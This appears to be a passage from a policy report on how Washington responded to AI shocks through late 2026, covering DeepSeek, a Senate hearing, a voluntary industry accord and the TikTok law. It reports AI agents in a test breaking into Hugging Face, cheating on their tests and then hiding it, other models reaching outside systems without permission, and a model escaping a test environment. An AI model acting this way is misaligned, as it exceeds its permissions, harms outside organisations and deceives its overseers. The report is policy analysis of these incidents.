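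The balloon is an imperfect guide because the United States had just used force and China had been caught doing something embarrassing, so Chinese officials had little to gain from answering. They might answer quickly if an AI agent were spreading through their own networks. The Moscow hotline also proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, which neither superpower wanted to join. The two leaders exchanged about twenty messages. The worst case is an incident that looks like an attack by the country being called. American and Chinese experts warned in September that leaders might then have only minutes to judge what had happened, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

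Even a channel that worked perfectly would carry news of an incident only after it had begun. Talks about what developers must do before they release a powerful system would be much closer to restraint, and Gilad Abiri, the legal scholar who disputes the case for deregulation, argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should hold them next.

### Conditions for restraint

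Four conditions seem to have helped in the earlier cases, though none of those cases met all of them from the start.

| Condition | Test ban | Chernobyl convention | Limits on virus research | US–China AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides could see the harm | Yes | Yes | Yes, but they disputed the cause | Only in small incidents so far |
| Others could check compliance | Yes, above ground | Mostly, with radiation detectors | Only for American grants | No method agreed |
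| Leaders feared escalation | Yes, after Cuba | To some extent | Not a main reason | Mainly over military AI |
| People campaigned for years at home | Yes | Not a main reason | Yes | The campaign is young |

Verification looks like the hardest condition to meet. Fallout from nuclear tests drifted across borders, where anyone could sample it, but outsiders cannot sample a model that a company keeps on its own computers. The models that broke into outside organisations in July were of this kind. American and Chinese testers can both download open-weight models, so a first AI agreement might follow the pattern of the 1963 test ban and set safety tests for openly released models while leaving secret ones alone. This would help limit misuse by criminals but would do little about loss of control inside a laboratory.

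Governments also owned the bombs they agreed not to test, whereas private companies are building AI. These companies compete with each other as well as with foreign rivals. In *Want AI Regulation?*, Laiq compares this to private laboratories racing to build nuclear weapons. Laiq wants a deal between Washington and Beijing first and regulation afterwards. A deal would weaken the argument that China won't slow down, but each government would still have to pass or enforce rules that its own companies might resist.

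The test-ban campaigners had no such deal to point to when they began. They spent years helping voters and senators understand fallout, and had public support well before they had a treaty. The 1963 treaty also needed a president who had been badly frightened and was willing to take political risks for it. Most Americans already tell pollsters that they want AI safety rules, but few name AI among their most important issues. A crisis could frighten a president into negotiating with Beijing, but if it convinced him that China had attacked, he would be more likely to react like the Soviet officials who wanted more missiles after the Cuban crisis.

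## How Washington reacted to DeepSeek and to the Hugging Face breach

Washington has reacted to two AI shocks that were too small to count as crises. The release of DeepSeek's model in January 2025 alarmed investors but hurt nobody. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Donald Trump was president both times, so the two cases at least show how the same administration treated a rival's success and an American accident.

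### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through problems step by step, on 20 January 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model then on sale. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of the model underlying R1 cost only about $5.6 million, a figure that left out earlier research. Investors began to doubt that AI companies would need so many expensive chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, which cut its market value by nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The shares rose about 9 percent the next day.

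The investor Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" the day before the fall. Trump told House Republicans that it should be "a wake-up call for our industries", although he also thought cheaper AI could be good.

The administration began speeding up AI before the market reacted to DeepSeek, so DeepSeek cannot explain all of its actions. Trump revoked President Biden's AI safety order on the day R1 came out, as the Republican platform had promised in 2024. Three days later, and four days before the market fell, he signed an order, published in the Federal Register (2025), that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

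| Measure | Date | Type of response | Link to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of Biden's safety order | 20 January 2025 | Acceleration | None; Republicans had promised it |
| Order for an AI action plan | 23 January 2025 | Acceleration | None visible; it came before the market fall |
| Senator Josh Hawley's bill to cut AI ties with China | 29 January 2025 | Foreign-targeted restriction | Direct, but Congress did not pass it |
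| Bans on DeepSeek on official devices | From late January 2025 | Foreign-targeted restriction | Direct |
| Licences for exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | April 2025 | Foreign-targeted restriction | Plausible |
| Support for American open-weight models in the action plan | July 2025 | Acceleration | Plausible |

Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to comply with earlier export controls. Officials were discussing limits on the chip within days of the market fall. The administration later imposed a licence requirement, but about three months after that, in July, it told Nvidia that it would grant licences. The most direct results of DeepSeek were therefore restrictions on Chinese technology, and the H20 licence requirement, which cost an American company the most, did not last.

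The acceleration would probably have happened without DeepSeek. DeepSeek gave supporters of acceleration a better argument, much as Sputnik helped an education secretary who already wanted to spend more on science teaching. Nobody with power in Washington responded to R1 by proposing safety rules for American developers, but R1 had done no damage that such rules could have prevented.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

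The July 2026 breach began as a test of hacking ability for which OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, according to Senate testimony by Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 eventually helped compromise Hugging Face. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports Painter's view that the break-in was "just an offshoot" of a larger effort by the agents to cheat on their tests, which they then spent days trying to hide.

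OpenAI disclosed the breach itself, so nobody had to work out who was responsible. Meta and Anthropic also reported incidents of their own. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by late September Anthropic had described four cases in which Claude models reached other organisations' systems without permission. These reports made it harder to dismiss the breach as one careless company's mistake.

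Fifteen state attorneys general took up the matter before the Senate inquiry began. State attorneys general can act under existing laws without waiting for Congress.

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened his inquiry on 10 September, more than a month after OpenAI's disclosure. After DeepSeek, he had introduced a bill within two days of the market fall. This time he wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to demand details of the breach and of "other incidents of AI models going rogue". The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess OpenAI's models. OpenAI replied that it had already investigated the breach and published a detailed report.

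The breach alone does not explain this timing. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was resigning because the companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes the senators as apparently responding to Coxon too. That week Senator Bernie Sanders also announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. It was the strictest restraint any member of Congress had proposed in response to these events, and Representative Greg Casar agreed to sponsor it in the House.

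Congress had a poor record of either regulating AI or speeding up its development. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, and Congress did little about it. The lack of a safety law after the breach therefore does not by itself show that the China argument won, because Congress had also failed to fund a race.

### The September argument over slowing down

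Some people inside the AI companies were calling for a slowdown before politicians took up the idea. In *Pacing consensus*, a blog post of 6 September, Sloan (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. Pachocki thought that no laboratory had made enough progress on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) and monitoring to keep going at full speed for much longer. He wrote, "I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace", and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

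On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive joined in with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His first reason was the speed of AI progress since about that summer. He also predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down.

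In the essay, Amodei combined his call for restraint with a warning that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. He asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, adds that Amodei wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Yet he wrote that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation. These positions are consistent if the United States can slow down safely only while it is well ahead. But a Chinese official could see them as a request that China cooperate in staying behind.

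On 14 September, when a reporter asked about the essay, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for everyone to work together on AI and condemned "confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). He was rejecting the chip restrictions more than safety rules, which Chinese regulators were tightening at the time.

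Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly agreed with Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) describes Altman as a supporter of a voluntary slowdown. But agreeing committed them to little, since none of the three had to stop work until the others did.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) doubted that AI companies should be in charge of slowing themselves down. He accepted Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company can gain from an industry-wide slowdown that preserves its lead. This is a reason for someone else to write the rules, but it does not make Amodei's warning wrong.

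Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown the day after the essay appeared. Speaking at his golf resort in Ireland, he conceded that "we can put guardrails" on AI, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that the United States was ahead and should stay there because "whoever wins with AI wins". His main reason for not slowing down was competition with China, even though China had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

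The split among leaders in Congress was more complicated. ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) quotes Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, who wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" but warned against losing "our edge" over China. He proposed a big meeting of industry leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, called for "decisive action now so that we can slow down" and criticised Republican leaders for letting members go home in late September. Neither offered a concrete plan.

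### The order and the accord of 29 September

Technology executives came to the White House for lunch on 29 September, a meeting similar to the one Johnson had wanted. That day Trump signed an executive order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" and an accord with six companies.

The order mostly changes vocabulary, replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Trump had complained to the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Federal agencies must use the new name in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI and exempts old rules, contracts and grants. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser,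 Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

That definition is the only part of the order likely to affect developers. A broad definition could bring ordinary software under a future AI law, while a narrow one could exclude all but a few models. The new name could also confuse people, because safety researchers already use "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense. If the government calls every chatbot super intelligence, it will be harder to explain what a ban like Sanders's would forbid.

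The accord addresses safety directly. It is one page long, plus a page of signatures from Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino describes four layers of controls, which the table shows alongside the order.

| Provision | Binding on | Closest of the four responses |
|---|---|---|
| Order: use "super intelligence" in official documents | Federal agencies | None |
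| Order: draft a legal definition in 60 days | The science adviser | None yet; it could decide whom later rules cover |
| Accord: monitor models for dangerous abilities, poor alignment and unintended hacking | Nobody | Restraint, if it became law |
| Accord: have an internal team check those controls | Nobody | Restraint, if it became law |
| Accord: hire an outside auditor or evaluator | Nobody | Restraint, if it became law |
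| Accord: give an independent board committee oversight of all this | Nobody | Restraint, if it became law |
| Accord: meet regularly to agree safety standards | Nobody | Restraint, if it became law |
| Accord: perhaps put the measures into law eventually | Nobody | A possible route to restraint |

The accord, as Mascellino describes it, contains no provision for companies to delay or withhold a model. Even if Congress made the whole accord mandatory, it would restrain companies only mildly, more like the state laws on reporting and audits than Amodei's slowdown. It also doesn't restrict Chinese technology, give officials control over who may use a model, or offer developers money. The clause on unintended hacking was clearly written in response to the summer's incidents.

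Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vice President Vance also praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

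The push for acceleration that day came from Trump's remarks alongside the accord, in which he repeated his support for building data centres quickly, although many communities opposed them and the midterm elections were five weeks away. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. The article says that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed for the company, and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump in 2025. The donation doesn't prove that money shaped the accord, but the administration had reasons besides China to be lenient with the industry.

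The administration had also been lenient with AI companies before the breach. In June, Trump's order on AI and cybersecurity asked developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The accord added outside audits and board oversight to what the White House wanted from companies, but the administration still preferred voluntary promises.

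Meanwhile, the companies kept developing AI. On the same day, OpenAI presented new products designed to work more independently, including a personal assistant. Altman said the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

### The Senate hearing of 30 September

The next day Hawley chaired a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". He had invited Altman, who declined to appear.

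The argument about China began after Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a future in which companies put AI systems in charge of building better ones. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, argued that the United States should keep developing AI while strengthening its safeguards. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," she said. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, thought policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slower development would disadvantage the country if China set no similar limits.

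Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, rejected the premise, asking whether a government that had severely restricted the internet and social media would really let rogue AI agents "go crazy" in its tightly controlled economy.

Gallego's point is a good answer to anyone who thinks China won't regulate AI. But it doesn't fully answer Ernst, who was talking about a pause, because Beijing could control AI agents strictly without slowing its developers. Ernst's objection doesn't apply to rules that would stop American agents from breaking into other people's computers without delaying the next model much. Ernst and Peters were worried about the speed of AI development and Gallego about control, so the senators disagreed less than they seemed to.

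Hawley made an argument for liability that doesn't depend on what China does: "If you break it, you pay for it." A developer whose agents caused no damage would owe nothing, so one that was confident in its safeguards could move as fast as it liked. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing negligence and consumer-protection laws might already cover some cases. He asked them to consider strict liability for cases where agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure, which would make the developer pay even if nobody could prove carelessness. Liability is weaker than a licensing rule because it applies after the harm, and a company might not be able to pay for a catastrophe.

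The witnesses also wanted earlier checks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development. He said of the recent incidents, "These are our warning shots." Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many such incidents, which would leave Congress judging the danger from an incomplete list.

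### What was binding by December 2026

By early December the breach had led to no new federal law. Developers' most important safety duties still came from the states, and California's had taken effect before the breach. The accord was still voluntary, but Illinois law will make one of the accord's four layers, the outside audit, compulsory for large developers in 2028.

Some companies had voluntarily gone further than the accord. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its own employees, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in November. These arrangements let outsiders see more of what happens inside a laboratory, but the companies can end them.

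In November, the Commerce Department did issue a binding rule on foreign access to overseas data centres. It covered one of the measures Amodei had asked for in September, though his essay may have had little to do with it. The part of his programme aimed at China therefore became law before the part aimed at companies like his.

One way to impose a binding limit on OpenAI was through the courts. On 29 September an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued the company in California under the state's computer-access law. It sought a court order to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and did not ask for damages. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious. Such an order would apply only to OpenAI and would not set a standard for the industry.

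All the more ambitious measures were still proposals. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced development, and Senate negotiators had been drafting a duty of care. In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offered principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: compulsory risk assessments; testing and audits; outside evaluators embedded in companies; a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over the job of improving AI; and pacing the frontier as a whole. The China objection applies mainly to the speed limit and the pacing. The other three would take a developer some time and money but need not delay its next model much, so they are more likely candidates for a law that Trump might sign.

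### How much two cases can show

The reactions to the two shocks seem to suggest that a Chinese success leads to restrictions on China, while an American accident leads to pressure to restrain American companies. Hawley followed this pattern when he tried to cut AI ties with China after DeepSeek and investigated OpenAI after the breach. But he has long criticized large technology companies, so he may have been more willing than most Republicans to investigate one.

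Comparing Washington's two reactions cannot show whether nationality or the accident mattered more, because DeepSeek was Chinese and had no accident, while OpenAI was American and had one. A serious break-in by a Chinese model would be a better test. Kimi K3's escape from a test environment in August was much too small an incident to provide one.

The timing also differed. DeepSeek's release came in the first week of a new administration that had already chosen acceleration. The argument over the breach came just before an election, when voters were angry about data centres and Barack Obama was urging Democrats to campaign on AI. The approaching election gave politicians a reason to criticise AI companies but left Congress little time to pass anything. AI was also far more capable by then, so a similar breach in January 2025 might have attracted less attention.

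Neither shock did enough harm to show how Washington would respond to a crisis. Nvidia's investors took large, temporary paper losses and Hugging Face was breached, but nobody died. Trump could answer the breach with a voluntary accord partly because it harmed so few people. He would find that much harder if an American AI agent had shut down hospitals.

After both DeepSeek and the Hugging Face breach, the administration mostly continued with what it already wanted to do, helping American developers and avoiding binding safety rules. The two cases are therefore better evidence of its existing preferences than of how a crisis would change policy. A crisis during Trump's term would lead to binding rules only if it were frightening enough to overcome those preferences, or if it came when Congress had enough votes to override a veto.

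## The 2024 TikTok law

Congress sometimes passes binding technology laws quickly, even without a crisis. In the spring of 2024, it took 50 days to pass the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which required the Chinese company ByteDance to give up TikTok's American business or lose the American market. The same legislative package contained a shorter law on data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals* reproduces the text of both laws.

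### How the law works

The law bars app stores from distributing or updating a "foreign adversary controlled application" in the United States, and hosting companies from running it there for American users. It does not punish anyone for using TikTok. A company that violates these rules can owe up to $5,000 for each American user who kept or obtained the app as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum penalty was about $850 billion. American companies such as Apple, Google and Oracle therefore faced the largest penalties.

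The law names ByteDance and TikTok, and covers any app they operate. The president can add other apps only if their operator is controlled by a foreign adversary, meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A company counts as controlled if it has its headquarters in one of these countries, or if people or companies from there direct it or own at least 20 percent of it. The company must also have more than a million monthly users who can share content with each other. Before adding an app, the president must publish a notice and explain the threat to Congress.

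ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling TikTok in a "qualified divestiture". For a sale to qualify, the president had to determine that no foreign adversary would control the app afterwards, and that the American business would have no operational relationship with its former owner. The law specifically rules out data-sharing agreements and cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos. ByteDance had 270 days to sell, until 19 January 2025. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place.

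### Why Congress moved so fast

The 50 days followed almost four years of failed attempts. The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) recounts that President Trump tried to ban TikTok with emergency economic powers in 2020, but federal judges blocked him. The Biden administration then spent two years negotiating a security agreement with ByteDance but found the company's offer inadequate. In December 2022 Congress banned TikTok from federal devices. The following March, TikTok's chief executive struggled to convince a House committee that the app protected users' data, according to CBS News' *TikTok CEO faces intense questioning from House committee* (2023). A broader Senate bill that year would have let the Commerce Department restrict many kinds of foreign technology, but it stalled after critics in both parties said it was too broad.

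| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Members introduce the bill | |
| 7 March | A House committee approves it | 50–0 |
| 13 March | The House passes it | 352–65 |
| 20 April | The House passes a revised version as part of a foreign-aid package | 360–58 |
| 23 April | The Senate passes the whole package | 79–18 |
| 24 April | President Biden signs it | |

House leaders brought the bill up under suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. The bill then went to a Senate committee, according to The Lobby News' *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024), and might have stayed there. In April the House gave ByteDance more time to sell and attached the bill to aid for Ukraine, Israel and the Indo-Pacific. Senators could then vote against the TikTok provision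 only by voting against the aid as well. The Senate's 79 votes are therefore weaker evidence of support for the law than the House's 352.

Lawmakers received classified briefings about what China could do with TikTok, according to the Benton Institute's *Appeals Court Upholds U.S. Ban of TikTok*. The briefings helped them justify their votes, although the public could not judge the evidence.

Targeting TikTok also made agreement easier. TikTok had one foreign owner, so Congress could demand a sale without deciding how every social media company should treat its users. The House committee's report, *House Report 118-417*, noted that the United States had restricted foreign ownership of broadcasters for more than a century. American competitors also had no reason to fight a law that might send them TikTok's users.

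TikTok probably helped its opponents when, on the day of the committee vote, it showed many users a message urging them to call their representatives. The calls, some of them from children, overwhelmed congressional offices. Several members said this was the kind of influence they feared. The bill already had broad support, though, so the campaign may have lost TikTok few votes.

Public demand doesn't explain the speed, because support for a ban had fallen in Pew's surveys from 50 percent in March 2023 to 38 percent that autumn. If Congress could restrict a popular Chinese app after support for a ban had fallen, it could probably restrict an unpopular Chinese AI company much more easily after a blackout.

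### What the Supreme Court decided

TikTok and a group of its users argued that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Supreme Court upheld it without dissent on 17 January 2025, a week after hearing the case and two days before the deadline.

The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. Courts almost always strike down laws that target speech because of its content. Other laws that burden speech can survive if they serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing it and do not burden much more speech than necessary. The Court applied this easier test because the government wanted to keep Americans' data from China, a concern unrelated to the content of the videos.

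TikTok replied that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to spy. But the Court gave "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions and did not require proof that China had already taken any data. The ruling could help a government that wanted to restrict Chinese AI after an incident but could not prove who was responsible.

The Court did not decide whether the government's other concern, that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw, could justify the law, because it found that Congress would have passed the law to protect data alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion". The Court also set aside the classified evidence, as the appeals court had done, and stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its decision, which meant that a law against any other speaker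 would need a separate analysis.

### How the president suspended the law

The Biden administration left enforcement to Trump, who took office the day after the deadline. TikTok had gone offline in the United States but was back before many users noticed, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). On his first day, Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He kept renewing the pause, and the last one ran until 23 January 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty*. The pauses gave TikTok just over a year, although the law allowed only one 90-day extension, on conditions that Trump had not met when the pauses began.

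Apple and Google still risked enormous penalties if they carried the app. Attorney General Pam Bondi therefore wrote to them and other companies to promise that they would face no liability. Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok ban* quotes her as "irrevocably relinquishing" the government's claims. Bondi argued that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's national security and foreign affairs duties, and that the law could not limit his powers in those areas.

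Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, objects that this would let a president set aside any trade or sanctions law that interfered with his foreign policy. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the law's wording allowed no such exception. Rozenshtein also doubts that the promises would bind a later administration. The president cited national security to suspend a law that Congress had passed on the same grounds.

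### The ownership deal

In September 2025 Trump approved a plan for a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, to run the American app. The deal closed on 22 January 2026. Oracle, the private-equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each took 15 percent, TechInformed reports. Other new investors took 5 percent, affiliates of existing ByteDance investors took 30.1 percent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just below the law's limit of 20 percent. The administration describes the company as majority American-owned. The new American investors hold at most 35 percent, so that can be true only if many of the affiliates are American.

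It is harder to establish whether the deal ended the "operational relationship". The joint venture says it is retraining the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. But Reuters reported in September 2025 that ByteDance would keep TikTok's American business operations while giving up control of the data, content and algorithm. Rozen (2026) notes in *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* that ByteDance has disclosed few details of the deal.

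Two investors in TikTok's competitors sued in March 2026, arguing that Trump's extensions were illegal and that the deal is also illegal because ByteDance still owns the algorithm and runs TikTok's shopping and advertising businesses (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Sued Over Sale of TikTok’s US Entity*). Ballou (2026), in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend*, asked the court to add a former TikTok employee who claims to know of continuing ties to ByteDance. The government replied that the suit came too late and that the investors had no right to bring it (MLex, *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal*, 2026). The law allows 90 days for such a challenge, and the investors sued 161 days after Trump approved the plan but 42 days after the deal closed. In July the appeals court left the government's objections for the judges who will hear the main case.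 Vamshidhar and Ligon (2026), in *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, describe the case as ongoing.

That same month the Justice Department explained why federal employees could use TikTok again. The 2022 ban covers TikTok and any successor provided by ByteDance or a company "owned by" ByteDance, and it has no exception for a divestiture. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concludes that "owned" means controlled, so ByteDance's 19.9 percent stake does not count as ownership. The opinion relies on a letter from the joint venture's own lawyer for the facts about TikTok's safeguards. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) replies that Congress banned TikTok by name and could have repealed the ban if it thought the new version was safe. In August, Vought's *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026) told agencies they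 could use the app.

Members of Congress can still ask questions, and TikTok is due to appear at a House committee's roundtable on 15 December after dropping out of an earlier appearance, according to Kommersant's *The Information* (2026). But Congress gave only the attorney general the power to seek penalties, and it let the president decide what counts as a divestiture.

A law to restrain AI developers would have the same weakness if Congress wrote it this way, because a president who thought a safety rule was helping China could decline to enforce it. Congress could make that harder by letting state attorneys general or injured people sue. The TikTok law still had some effect, since without it ByteDance would have had much less reason to give up most of its American business.

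### What the law did to American companies

The TikTok law restricted which foreign apps Apple, Google and Oracle could carry, but it did not limit what American companies could do with their own users' data. *In TikTok v. Garland, Supreme Court Sends Good Vibes for Privacy Laws* (McBrien, 2025) points out that TikTok is far from the only company that abuses personal data.

Bills to deal with the wider problem stalled. A general privacy bill passed a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022 but never reached the floor, and its successor failed in 2024. In July 2024 the Senate passed a children's online safety bill by 91 votes to 3, but the House did not vote on it. These bills stalled partly because they lacked a foreign target, but also because members disagreed about overriding state privacy laws, letting people sue and restricting speech. The TikTok bill mostly avoided these issues.

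The data-broker act in the same package did bind American companies. It forbids brokers from selling or otherwise providing Americans' sensitive personal data to a foreign adversary or any company controlled by one. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it. The law firm Pillsbury warned that the two acts could affect many industries.

But a broker can still sell the same records to an American buyer. The act restricts only whom American companies may supply. Congress could easily pass a similar law for AI after a crisis, for example by forbidding American developers to give Chinese companies access to their best models. This would be a foreign-targeted restriction, even though it would bind only American companies.

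### Whether the same design would work for AI

The TikTok law covers any chatbot app that ByteDance operates, but it would probably not cover one from DeepSeek or Moonshot if users could not see each other's conversations. Congress could extend the law to such chatbots by changing a definition, and it already has bills before it on Chinese AI models. App stores would then have to remove the chatbots, and American hosting companies would have to stop hosting them. Americans could still reach a chatbot's website on servers in China, because the law does not require internet providers to block anything.

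The Court's reasoning would fit this case fairly well, since a chatbot sends people's questions, and sometimes their medical or business secrets, to its operator. It fits an open-weight model badly, because if a hospital in Ohio downloads Kimi and runs it on its own computers, Moonshot need not receive any data. The government would have to justify a ban on other grounds, perhaps by arguing that the model contained hidden flaws or was too good at hacking, and the Court has not said whether that would be enough.

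| Question | Chinese chatbot app | Chinese weights on a hospital's computers | American closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a foreign adversary control the operator? | Yes | No, the hospital operates it | No |
| Could app stores and hosts cut it off? | Mostly | No, the hospital already has a copy | Yes, but the law gives them no reason to |
| Would a new owner remove the danger? | It could protect users' data | No, the weights would stay the same | No |

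Congress could ban American websites from offering the weights of Chinese models for download, but the ban would not affect copies already downloaded. Officials would also have to decide whether a Chinese model that an American company had retrained still counted as Chinese. These problems did not arise with TikTok, because ByteDance ran the service and could switch it off.

The TikTok law's design would help even less against a dangerous American model. If an American company's AI agent wiped the records of several hospitals, there would be no foreign owner to force into a sale. Congress could still penalise intermediaries, as the TikTok law does, for instance by fining cloud companies that host powerful models that have had no outside safety test. Such a law would affect American and Chinese developers alike. It would be harder to pass than the TikTok bill, because American AI companies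 would have a reason to oppose it and could argue that it helped China.

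## Restrictions on Chinese AI models and their effect on American developers

The argument that a rule would help China doesn't work against limits on Chinese models, and Congress and the White House have spent nearly two years considering such limits. By early December 2026 they had mostly restricted government use, and private companies could still use Chinese models. But some of the proposals would also bind American companies, so a crisis blamed on China could indirectly lead to new domestic rules.

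### Keeping Chinese models out of government

The first bans came within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1. The Navy and NASA told their staff not to use DeepSeek, and Texas, New York and Virginia barred it from state employees' official devices by mid-February 2025. Congress later included a ban for the Pentagon in the defence act for fiscal 2026. The ban covers AI from DeepSeek and from High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

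Civilian agencies have more freedom. In September 2026, Reuters found a federal website using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

Two bills would close this gap. The No Adversarial AI Act of June 2025 would require the government to publish a list of foreign adversaries' models and update it every 180 days, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over 'threat'* (2025). MeriTalk adds that agencies would need approval from Congress and the White House budget office to use such models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight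 Models* (Zhou, 2026) explains that this bill would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on a restricted model, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The annual defence bill is a more likely route for restrictions, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Section 1651 of the Senate's version for fiscal 2027, which Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) reproduces, would add ten Chinese developers to the Pentagon's ban, including Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. It would also require the Pentagon to issue guidance on a wider group of companies, which current law requires it only to "consider issuing".

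This year's bill has met opposition for reasons unrelated to AI. Senate Democrats blocked it in July to protest the war with Iran, and the House passed its own version by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a Senate committee's text. A month later, the former congressman Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to pass the bill without harming the chip industry.

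### The reaction to Kimi K3

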